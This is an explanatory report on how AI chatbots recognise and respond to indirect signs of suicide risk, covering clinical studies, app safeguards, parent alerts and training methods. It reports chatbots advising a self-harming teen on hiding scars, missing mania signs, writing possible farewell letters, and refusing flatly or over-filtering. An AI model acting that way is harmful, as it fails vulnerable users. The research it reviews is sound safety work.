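Goel and colleagues' experiment also suggests that noticing a disclosure isn't enough to produce a good reply. They gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with or without a label describing what the post expressed. Without labels, the main fault in the replies was inattention to what the person had said. With labels, the models engaged more often, but on one set of 1,504 Reddit posts the share of replies with at least one fault rose for four of the eight models and fell significantly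 for none. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels reduced refusals and other failures to engage from 12.9% to 1.2% but increased faulty replies from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some of the new faults were irrelevant or unreliable support resources.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about farewell letters. The posts were disclosures, not requests for a task, and an automated judge scored the replies. A label might help more when the user's message contains no sign of distress, because it would then add information the message lacks.

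These explanations can all be true of the same model. It might miss faint signs of risk, continue despite stronger ones because it has learned to finish tasks, and write fiction because its developer allows it. Weng and colleagues point out that tests of behaviour can't show whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it but didn't refuse. Transluce's evaluation has this limitation too.

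A different experiment could separate some of the causes. Researchers could give a model the same letter request after an ordinary conversation and after one with signs of risk, and separately ask it each time whether the user might be in danger. If it gave the same answer both times, it probably missed the signs. If it recognised the danger only in the risky conversation but wrote the letter in both, the problem would be how it acts on what it recognises, and more training examples of subtle distress would be the wrong remedy. Repeating the comparison with story requests would help test the policy explanation, because a model that follows a general rule permitting fiction should write the story even when it correctly says that the user is at risk.

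## Inferring risk from a whole conversation

Suppose a user says she can see no future, and an hour later asks for help with a letter to her brother. The model has to remember the earlier remark, connect it to the request, judge what the letter is probably for, and adjust its reply accordingly. If it fails at any of these steps, it will help her write an ordinary letter.

In a short chat, the model still has access to the remark because the app normally sends the whole conversation with each new message. The remark can drop out if the conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, or if the user opens a new chat. Some apps carry notes from one chat to the next, but the notes might include that the user has a brother and omit that she has lost hope.

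The other steps are harder. Early signs of risk are often weak, so a model has to combine several remarks that each mean little on their own. It can detect that a user is unhappy and still misinterpret a particular request, since unhappy people also need help with ordinary tasks like writing to a landlord or applying for a job. It can also correctly identify a request as risky but still fulfill it.

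### How much one message can show

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence from a user at risk, divided by the probability of seeing it from anyone else. This example uses OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% as the share of users at risk. It also uses two invented ratios, in which a user at risk is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask for the letter and 30 times as likely to have said earlier that they saw no future.

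The starting odds are 0.0015 / 0.9985, or about 0.0015. The request multiplies them by 20, to 0.03, a probability of about 3%. The earlier remark multiplies them by 30, to 0.90, a probability of about 47%.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of risk | People not at risk for each person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.15% | 666 |
| Letter request only | 0.030 | 3% | 33 |
| Earlier remark only | 0.045 | 4% | 22 |
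| Both | 0.90 | 47% | 1.1 |

If a model flagged people based on the letter request alone, it would wrongly flag 33 people for every one it flagged correctly. If it flagged only those who had also made the earlier remark, it would be right almost half the time. An explicit request is stronger evidence because few people who are not at risk write one. If people at risk were 5,000 times more likely than others to send such a message, the message alone would raise the probability of risk to 88%.

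Several weak signs can together be strong evidence of risk. If five independent remarks are each twice as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who isn't, together they multiply the odds of risk by 32, slightly more than the single remark in the example. A model that dismisses each remark as too weak to matter ignores all of that evidence, even though each dismissal looks reasonable on its own.

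The probability needed depends on how the model would respond. If b is the benefit of a response to a user at risk and c is its harm to anyone else, the response is worthwhile when the probability of risk is above c / (b + c). Asking the user how she is doing does little harm. If the question does 50 times as much good to a user at risk as it does harm to someone else, the threshold is about 2%. The letter request alone puts the probability above that, though 33 people writing to their brothers would be asked unnecessarily. Refusing to write the letter does more harm. If the benefit is only twice the harm, the threshold is 33%, and the model would need the earlier remark too.

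### Novelists and the bereaved

The example multiplies 20 by 30, which is correct only if the remark and the request are independent. Among people who aren't at risk, for instance, those who made the remark must be no more likely than the rest to ask for the letter. Novelists are an exception, because someone writing a book about a suicide may both type out a character's despair and ask for the character's last letter.

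Even a small group like this can lower the probability considerably. Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk. If 30% of them make the remark and 20% ask for the letter, compared with 1% of everyone else in each case, then 90 people at risk do both, and so do about 100 others by coincidence, which gives the 47%. But if the others include 1,000 people who are grieving or writing about suicide, and 10% of them do both, that adds 100 false alarms and lowers the probability to 31%.

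A widow might tell a chatbot that she can't imagine life without her husband, then ask for help with a goodbye letter to read at his funeral. If the chatbot answered with only a helpline number, she could reasonably feel that it had ignored what she said. But she may be at risk of suicide as well as grieving.

More context can also lower the estimated risk. If a user has spent three weeks discussing plot and chapter lengths, the letter is probably for the book. Simply saying that it is for a novel is weaker evidence, because someone who wants the letter for herself can say the same.

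Denials are weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose that, when asked directly, 90% of users who aren't at risk say they are fine, but so do 60% of those who are. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, so a denial lowers the probability of risk only from 47% to 38%. A model that stops treating the user as at risk after one denial gives that denial far too much weight.

Clinicians find this judgement difficult too. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, an article in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports how well clinicians' assessments predicted suicide attempts over the next 90 days. Given one patient who went on to make an attempt and one who didn't, clinicians had rated the first as higher risk 77% of the time in outpatient settings but only 60% in emergency departments, where guessing would give 50%. Statistical models that combined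 all 87 items the clinicians had recorded scored 87% and 76%. The clinicians had recorded useful evidence that their overall judgements didn't reflect, so even trained people have trouble combining signs. Deciding whether to ask a question now is easier than predicting the next three months, but a chatbot knows much less about the person than a clinician does.

### What gets lost in a long conversation

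Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assesses how four chatbots responded to testers posing as teenagers with mental health problems. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, carried out the assessment with psychiatrists at Stanford. They used single prompts and long conversations to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI on teen accounts, and Claude, which has no teen accounts because its terms require users to be adults.

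All four chatbots generally responded well when a single prompt plainly mentioned suicide or self-harm. When a tester wrote openly about self-harm, ChatGPT gave two crisis lines and urged the user to tell a trusted adult. In a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way of coping, then asked for products to hide the scars for swim team, and ChatGPT recommended some. Like the letter, this was an indirect request, and the sign of risk was in the tester's previous message. ChatGPT almost certainly still had access to that message, so the failure must have come at a later step.

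Common Sense Media calls this "memory without judgment". It also found that the chatbots missed signs spread over several messages, including symptoms of psychosis and eating disorders. Claude was better at connecting these signs. It linked a sudden tattoo, trouble concentrating and a wish to leave school, and stayed concerned when the tester played them down. But in a conversation about eating, Claude treated the symptoms as a digestive problem until the tester mentioned losing a lot of weight.

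Sometimes a chatbot raised a concern and then dropped it. Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating but switched to advice about stomach trouble when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini urged a tester who had not slept for two days to rest. When the tester then sent a burst of excited messages, which a clinician might well read as a further sign of mania, Gemini offered a study plan instead.

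The assessment gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It also does not isolate the effect of conversation length, because the long conversations were less explicit than the single prompts. ChatGPT might have given the same advice about scars if the tester had put both remarks in one message.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, measured how chatbots' replies change over a conversation. In their system, SIM-VAIL, a language model played 30 types of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky action. Each type talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another language model scored the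 replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The scores rose as the conversations went on, steeply for users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. Individual conversations either stayed safe, got worse gradually, went wrong almost at once, or went wrong and then recovered. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute much of the harm to ordinary supportiveness. For example, if a chatbot sympathises each time a depressed user calls himself a burden, ten such replies might strengthen the belief, even though each could be kind on its own.

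Part of the rise is probably due to the researchers telling the simulated user to plan messages likely to draw out a failure. The rise isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. Its average was 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played the user and did the scoring.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation and replaced it, and no other message, with a safer one. This made later replies less concerning for at least five more exchanges, though only by about 0.4 points. The result suggests that early replies matter because the model continues from what it has already written.

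In another experiment, researchers replaced the user's message just before the bad reply with a calmer one, and the chatbot's next reply became much less concerning. This may be a problem for indirect requests, because a model that responds mainly to the latest message might become less cautious when a suicidal user moves from despair to a calm, polite request for a letter. The experiment didn't test this case.

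Scores like these depend on judgements that clinicians often disagree about. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges from SIM-VAIL, the correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge. Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings. It also employs Matthew Nour, who supervised the study, and has Weilnhammer as a paid consultant. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

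### Recognising risk and acting on it

Mpathic's benchmark, mPACT, is meant to separate failures to detect risk from poor responses. Clinicians assess how well a model detects risk, interprets the signs, and responds. The company's announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026), reports that models often recognised distress even when users didn't state it directly, but that their responses were less consistent.

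On that account, the problem is mostly in how the models respond. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of the company, put more emphasis on their failure to detect risk when she told Axios that "almost all the models struggled with more nuanced risk signals." The results for individual models suggest that both problems occur. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, Gemini 2.5 Flash did well in the suicide conversations when the risk was obvious but was weaker on subtle early signs. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score.

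Mpathic sells its services to leading AI laboratories and discloses that it may have tested some of its clients' models. It says it applies the same standards to all of them. Its announcement ranks models without giving failure rates, so readers can't tell how large the differences are. Mpathic also benefits from the conclusion that models are improving but still need work, though that conclusion may still be correct.

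Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) give much more detail in *DistressBench*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and they tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also wrote a list of things a good reply to each conversation should do, starting from a model's draft. Three language models then voted on whether each reply had done these things.

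Models were good at avoiding harm but worse at actively helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmlessness, 82.5% for identifying distress, 70.3% for directing the user to suitable resources, and 46.0% for de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the user's distress. These percentages weight the criteria by importance.

The best-known result is the "recognition-action gap". Rein and colleagues took the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, and counted how often it then missed at least one step on resources:

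12,824 / 36,337 = 35.3%

Rein and colleagues checked a random 200 of the conversations in the gap, using a language model to code them and a researcher to recheck 20. The chatbot had encouraged the user to contact some kind of human help in 94.5% of the 200, and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Most of the failures were incomplete or too general, such as advice to talk to someone when the clinician had asked for a specific service. The figure is therefore not the share of conversations without a referral, though it is easy to misread that way. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an article for TIME, describes the models as good at spotting distress but frequently failing to refer users to resources.

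Only 5.5% of the 200 conversations offered no route to human help. If every conversation outside the gap offered one, the share with no referral among all recognised conversations was about 2% (5.5% of 35.3%). Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that in an earlier test, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations. The two tests used different conversations and standards, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

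Rein and colleagues' totals also allow a rough comparison between failures to recognise a crisis and failures to act on it. The researchers could measure both in 713 conversations, which they ran three times with each of 25 models, for a total of 53,475 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one recognition criterion | 17,138 | 32% |
| Met every recognition criterion, missed a resource step | 12,824 | 24% |
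| Met every criterion of both kinds | 23,513 | 44% |

Incomplete recognition was therefore more common than the gap reported in the headlines, and the balance between the two differs by model. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for identifying distress, so detection is the obvious thing to improve first in that model. The model with the smallest gap recognised the crisis in more than four fifths of its attempts but still missed a resource step in 15.9% of those.

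The 32% probably overstates how often models failed to notice the crisis. The criteria didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it, and clinicians agreed on identification only 75.1% of the time. A reply that asked whether the user was safe without naming the danger might have failed. In these tests, as in Transluce's evaluation, detection can only be inferred from the reply.

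Every user in DistressBench is in distress, so a model that treated everyone as suicidal would lose few points on recognition. Users state their distress explicitly in 77% of the conversations, and most want support rather than help with a task. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about requests for letters, where the signs are less obvious and the model has a task to complete.

### Why a model might recognise risk and still leave something out

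Rein and colleagues tested whether models could tell what was missing from their replies. They showed each of 22 models its own earlier reply alongside a clinician's reply that included the missing step, and asked which was better. They then gave the model the criterion it had missed and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the missed criteria, by weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but hadn't chosen it as the better one. For only 4.1%, the model couldn't tell which reply met the criterion.

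When the missing step concerned resources, the models defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written explanations. Style accounts for some of their preference for replies without the missing step. Models chose the clinician's reply 10.4% of the time, but chose another chatbot's reply that included the step 34.0% of the time when researchers substituted it. Still, many omissions seem to reflect a different standard for a good reply, which more training on subtle signs of distress wouldn't change.

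Some of the omissions may be appropriate. Rein and colleagues scored only the final reply, because that is the one the user is left with. In 21% of the longer conversations they checked, the model had pointed the user to human help earlier but not in its final reply. A user who got a helpline number two messages ago may not need it again, although repeating it would matter if the danger had since grown.

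The scoring rule also makes it hard to tell whether models got worse as conversations went on. Models met 68.5% of the criteria in conversations with several user messages, compared with 74.2% in those with one. This is consistent with Common Sense Media's findings, but almost all the longer conversations had just three user messages, and they may have been harder or been scored on more demanding criteria.

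A safety filter can also respond to the wrong signs. Claude Fable 5, which the researchers reached through an API, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% for conversations in the "escalation pattern" category and 0.8% for those about suicide planning and preparation. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacted more to agitation than to danger, though they couldn't tell whether it belonged to the model's developer or to the intermediary API service. Their conclusion fits less well when conversations are grouped by crisis stage instead of topic. Final replies were then empty 17.8% of the time at the planning stage, compared with 2.4% at the stage of suicidal ideation.

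A model can also respond to growing signs of risk in a way that clinicians wouldn't want. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) compared replies with guidelines adapted from clinical principles. One open model became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they disclosed more signs of risk. Since the signs affected its replies, the problem wasn't a failure to detect them.

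Common Sense Media would not necessarily object. It recommends that when a chatbot detects a mental health concern in a teenager, it should give crisis resources, urge the teenager to contact a trusted adult and stop asking follow-up questions, because a long conversation with a chatbot can delay real help. That advice makes sense for a teenager with a parent in the next room, but it is riskier for an adult who has told nobody else and may close the app.

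## Crisis banners, classifiers and alerts outside the model

When a model misses the risk behind a request, the app around the model may still detect it. Developers add several safeguards to their consumer apps to do this, but most of these safeguards don't change the model's reply.

### What each safeguard does

In most of these safeguards, a classifier scores a message or a stretch of conversation, and the app acts if the score passes a threshold.

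| Safeguard | What sets it off | What changes for the user | Does it alter the model's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | A high classifier score | Helpline details appear beside the reply | No |
| Routing | Signs of acute distress | A different model answers, often more slowly | Yes, from then on |
| Teen settings | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Stricter instructions and filters apply | Yes |
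| Human review | A flagged conversation | Often nothing straight away | No, the user already has the reply |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of serious danger | Another person learns of the danger | No |

An app can use the same classifier with different thresholds for banners and alerts. The threshold for a banner can be low because an unnecessary one only takes up a little screen space for, say, a novelist writing about suicide. An alert needs stronger evidence because it can do harm. It might frighten a parent for no reason or reveal a child's suicidal thoughts to a violent parent. Alerting a trusted contact whom the user chose in advance avoids some of this danger, but only for users who have someone to choose.

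A human reviewer can weigh a conversation more carefully than a classifier, but there are too many conversations for people to read them all. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and each case took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 3,750 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. Reviewers would also usually see the conversation only after the user had the letter.

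Adding a classifier helps most when it catches the cases that the model misses. Let a be the share of risky conversations the model misses, b the share the classifier misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If the model and the classifier each miss 30% of cases (an invented figure) and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. With a correlation of 0.8, both miss about 26%, so the classifier adds little. The correlation is probably high for indirect requests, since a polite request for a letter gives neither much to detect. A classifier that covers the whole conversation has a better chance of catching the risk, but it also has to infer it from faint signs.

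Even clear signs of suicidal ideation may not trigger a crisis banner. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner for 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal ideation. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 58%.

### Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs

Transluce found that, apart from banners, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the API. There may be exceptions, but the finding gives little reason to expect an app to stop a model from writing a farewell letter or a story about the user's death.

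Suppose the app shows a crisis banner when a user says she sees no future, and she later asks the model for help with a letter to her brother. By then the banner may have scrolled out of view, or the app may show it again beside the letter. If she never made the earlier remark, the app may show no banner, even though the model writes the same letter in all three cases.

Banners are still worth having because people can check the helpline details in advance, and a banner can appear even when the model's reply is poor.

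Transluce could test GPT-4o and other older models only through the API, so better banners can't explain why the newer models did better in the API tests. But its results don't show how much safer the apps have become for users, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests suggest that GPT-4o wasn't reliably safer in the app.

### Thirty questions, asked 30,000 times

A larger test of single questions found a clear difference between apps and APIs. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the 30 questions from McBain's 2025 study. In March 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama each question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API.

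Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. An automated judge then labelled each reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, general safety messages and replies that only redirected the user to a helpline counted as not direct. The judge agreed with human raters on 289 of 300 replies.

| Risk of answering | Questions | Direct replies, API | Direct replies, app |
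|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High | 5 | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 10 | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| Low or very low | 9 | almost 100% | 98.5% |
| All | 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

The six very-high-risk questions are the most informative. Three asked how to carry out an attempt. In 1,500 tries each way, the models never answered these through the API and answered three times through the apps, so the apps made little difference. The other three asked for dangerous facts without stating a purpose. The models answered those about half the time through the API but 9% of the time in the apps.

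The apps therefore made the most difference when the user didn't state a purpose but the subject was plainly alarming. A request for a farewell letter may also leave the purpose unstated, but it needn't mention anything alarming, so the same safeguards could easily miss it. The study doesn't test this, because none of its prompts ask for letters or stories or follow an earlier conversation.

Cantor and colleagues also report that using the app multiplied the odds of a direct reply by 0.09. This looks like a much larger effect than the fall from 77.4% to 62.2%, which by itself gives an odds ratio of about 0.48. The two figures differ because the statistical model estimates the effect on a given question, accounting for chatbots answering some questions almost always and others almost never. The 95% interval, 0.08 to 0.10, is probably too narrow, because the main model assumes that using an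 app changes the odds by the same factor for every question and chatbot, while the results show large differences.

Gemini gave slightly more direct replies in its app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%). ChatGPT gave fewer direct replies in its app than through the API overall, but on the very-high-risk questions it gave 35 in 600 tries in the app and only one through the API. Claude gave 289 direct replies to those questions through the API and none in the app.

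Fewer direct replies don't always make a chatbot safer. When someone having suicidal thoughts asked for advice, Grok answered directly every time through the API and never in its app. Some of the app's replies may have included a helpline, but a person asking for advice needs more than that. Across all questions about support and treatment, the share of direct replies fell from 91.2% through the API to 72.4% in the apps.

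When chatbots directly answered a question rated high or very high, they also referred the user to crisis resources or a professional 73.9% of the time in the apps and 64.4% of the time through the API. The researchers recorded replies as plain text, so these figures may leave out some banners.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Part of the disagreement with Transluce comes from which chatbots each study compared. Transluce's special access covered the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In Cantor and colleagues' data, those three chatbots together replied directly 75.1% of the time through the API and 69.3% in the apps, a gap of about six points. Grok and Llama together replied directly 80.9% of the time through the API and 51.4% in the apps, a gap of more than 29 points. Most of the overall gap between the API and the apps therefore comes from Grok and Llama, which Transluce's special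 access did not cover.

This doesn't remove the disagreement. On the very-high-risk questions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave direct replies 21.4% of the time through the API and 6.7% in the apps, a difference due almost entirely to Claude. But both findings can be right, because Transluce scored whole conversations, and a safeguard that blocks answers to alarming questions could work well without making a model any less likely to write a story or reinforce a delusion.

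Neither comparison shows which safeguard is responsible, because an app can differ from the API in its instructions to the model, memory, classifiers and model version. Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish the standing instructions for their apps, while OpenAI and Meta do not. They suggest that companies give evaluators a stable way to test the consumer product itself, which would make the apps much easier to compare.

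The difference also matters for people who have never used the API themselves, because developers build tutoring tools, games and mental health services on it. Those products lack the chatbot app's safeguards unless their makers add their own, and a small games studio, for example, is unlikely to have a clinician who can advise on how its characters should respond when a child talks about dying. Cantor and colleagues tested the API without standing instructions where they could, so they expect many products built on the API to fall between their API and app results.

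### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17, not a separate model. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert by email, text message or push notification when OpenAI's systems detect "high-risk situations." OpenAI says these cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since the launch, eating disorders.

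Before testing the product, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send them. They worried that unreliable alerts would give parents a false sense of safety. Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, later told Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that parents who trust the announcements will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble."

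The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, published *ChatGPT for Teens* in October 2026. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

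Alerts did arrive in the institute's longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another such account and again received two alerts, each within an hour of raising the relevant topic. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more as the disclosures continued.

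The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) misleadingly implies a success rate of less than 1%. Only 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, and some concerned conditions outside the alerts' stated scope. A sensible system also wouldn't send a parent a new alert for every message. The failures on the new accounts are more serious.

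OpenAI disputed the results, saying the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The company also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and later added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

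That reply weakens the institute's evidence but doesn't invalidate it. The accounts linked for less than three hours can't show how well ChatGPT detects danger, and the institute doesn't give the number linked for longer. If six were, for example, a system that sent an alert in 39% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of sending none. Such a system would be unreliable, but much better than one that never worked.

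The institute thinks alerts depend on a build-up of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one disclosure is. Its results fit this explanation, but they include only four alerts, and the accounts that produced them also differed from the new accounts in time linked and number of messages sent. A better test would use accounts that had all been linked for several weeks, half with ordinary homework chats and half with earlier disclosures, and then run the same crisis conversation on each.

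A missed alert may sometimes be better for the teenager. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and fears what he would do if he found out. A system that alerted every linked parent after every disclosure would look perfect on this test, but it could put her in danger.

These tests also used much clearer signs of risk than an indirect request gives. If explicit disclosures often fail to trigger an alert, parents have little reason to expect one when a child asks only for help with a letter.

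### Teen settings and the replies themselves

Unlike alerts, the teen settings can change what the model writes. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource before and after the launch. The share of replies naming a helpline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. For suicide and self-harm prompts, the share naming a helpline fell from 88% to 77%.

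The share of replies offering any professional help or helpline fell only slightly, from 77% to 74%. With 201 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so this could easily be chance. The fall in helplines is less likely to be chance. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings didn't necessarily cause it.

The institute's reviewers judged much of the advice after the launch clinically sound, and some of it better than before. The replies were about half as long, but they used harder words and contained far fewer questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to prompts that called for a crisis resource contained a question, often about the teenager's immediate safety. Afterwards, only 13% did. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't call for any.

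When testers asked ChatGPT to role-play a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, it wrote that it wouldn't play such a scene, then began it in the next sentence. The teen settings had apparently led the model to state the rule but not follow it.

Parts of the app outside the model also failed to act on what testers said in the chat. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies, but the app never switched those accounts to the teen settings in about 1,000 prompts over seven days. In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, and the app interrupted with a prompt to choose between two replies.

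The app's memory can fail in a similar way. After a tester disclosed symptoms of psychosis and then said they had been joking, ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. If a suicidal teenager retracted a disclosure in the same way and asked for a goodbye letter in a new chat a week later, the model might have no record of the remark that made the request alarming.

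## Replies other than refusal, and how models are trained to give them

Banners and alerts don't change what the model writes, so a user in danger still depends mostly on the reply. When a requested letter may be a suicide note, the model has more options than writing it or refusing, and clinicians favour some of them over others in their guidance.

### Six ways to answer one request

Suppose again that a woman says she can see no future and, an hour later, asks for help with a letter telling her brother how much he has meant to her.

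| Reply | What the model does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Writes the letter, perhaps adding a helpline number | She may now have a finished farewell note |
| Refuse | Declines and gives a helpline number | She may close the app |
| Ask about the purpose | Asks what the occasion is | She can say it is his birthday |
| Ask directly about suicide | Mentions her earlier remark and asks if she is thinking of killing herself | The question may startle someone who has only had a bad day |
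| Decline the task but stay | Holds off on the letter and asks how she is | If she isn't at risk, she loses help with an ordinary letter |
| Do a safer version | Helps her tell her brother how bad things are and ask him to ring | She could edit it back into a goodbye |

The best reply probably combines several of these. The model could return to something she said earlier, ask whether she is having thoughts of suicide, and wait for her answer before helping with the letter. If she says yes, it can ask whether she is in immediate danger, give her a helpline, and offer to help her tell her brother. If she says no, it can help with the letter but should stay alert, since a denial is weak evidence that she isn't suicidal.

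This resembles Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that crisis lines use and that people without clinical training can learn. As Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, the helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might play this role instead of acting as emergency services.

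*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites research which found that asking about suicide in clinical settings may reduce suicidal thoughts and doesn't induce them, despite the common worry that it will. It also cites an analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly were more consistently effective than those that avoided it. A chatbot isn't a clinical setting, and a course of treatment is much more than one question, but this evidence gives developers little reason to train models to avoid the subject.

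The guidance is less helpful on whether to write the letter, because Question, Persuade, Refer was designed for conversations in which nobody asks the helper to draft anything. The argument for holding off is that writing a farewell note is preparatory behaviour. It does not rely on evidence that withholding a note saves lives.

### Rewarding a safe and useful reply

In simple refusal training, a grader checks whether the model refused a harmful request, so a curt refusal scores as well as one in which the model also asks the user how she is. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within a safety limit.

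One simple reward of this kind multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, each between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

A reply gets a very low score if it is helpful but dangerous, or safe but useless. The table illustrates this with invented scores for replies to the woman's request. For simplicity, the helpfulness score is the same whether the grader reads the whole conversation or only the request.

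| Reply | h | s, whole conversation | Reward | s, request only | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full letter | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Direct question, letter on hold | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Letter asking her brother to ring | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The full letter and the flat refusal both get the lowest score if the grader reads the whole conversation. But if the grader reads only the request, the full letter scores much higher than the other replies, and the training makes the problem worse.

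Safe completion is easiest to apply when the danger is in the text of the reply. For example, a model can answer a chemistry question in general terms and leave out the hazardous details. But a farewell letter may contain no objectionable sentences, so judging the reply instead of the request doesn't help much unless the grader also considers what the user said earlier.

### Written policies and clinicians' examples

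OpenAI also trains its models to reason about written rules before they answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. The training uses a large and varied set of examples and covers how to respond to signs of mental health problems. In October 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to explicitly tell models to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk.

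A model trained this way could apply such a rule to a letter request that looks nothing like its training examples, but it may do little reasoning before it replies. OpenAI ran the safety tests for *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use.

OpenAI relies partly on clinicians for its mental health rules. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with its October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies. One reply OpenAI published from this work is to a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply gently contradicts him, suggests calming exercises, encourages him to talk to someone he trusts and gives a crisis number. A question about which part frightens him most then gives him a reason to continue talking.

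OpenAI tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Under automated grading, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. In a separate review with a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

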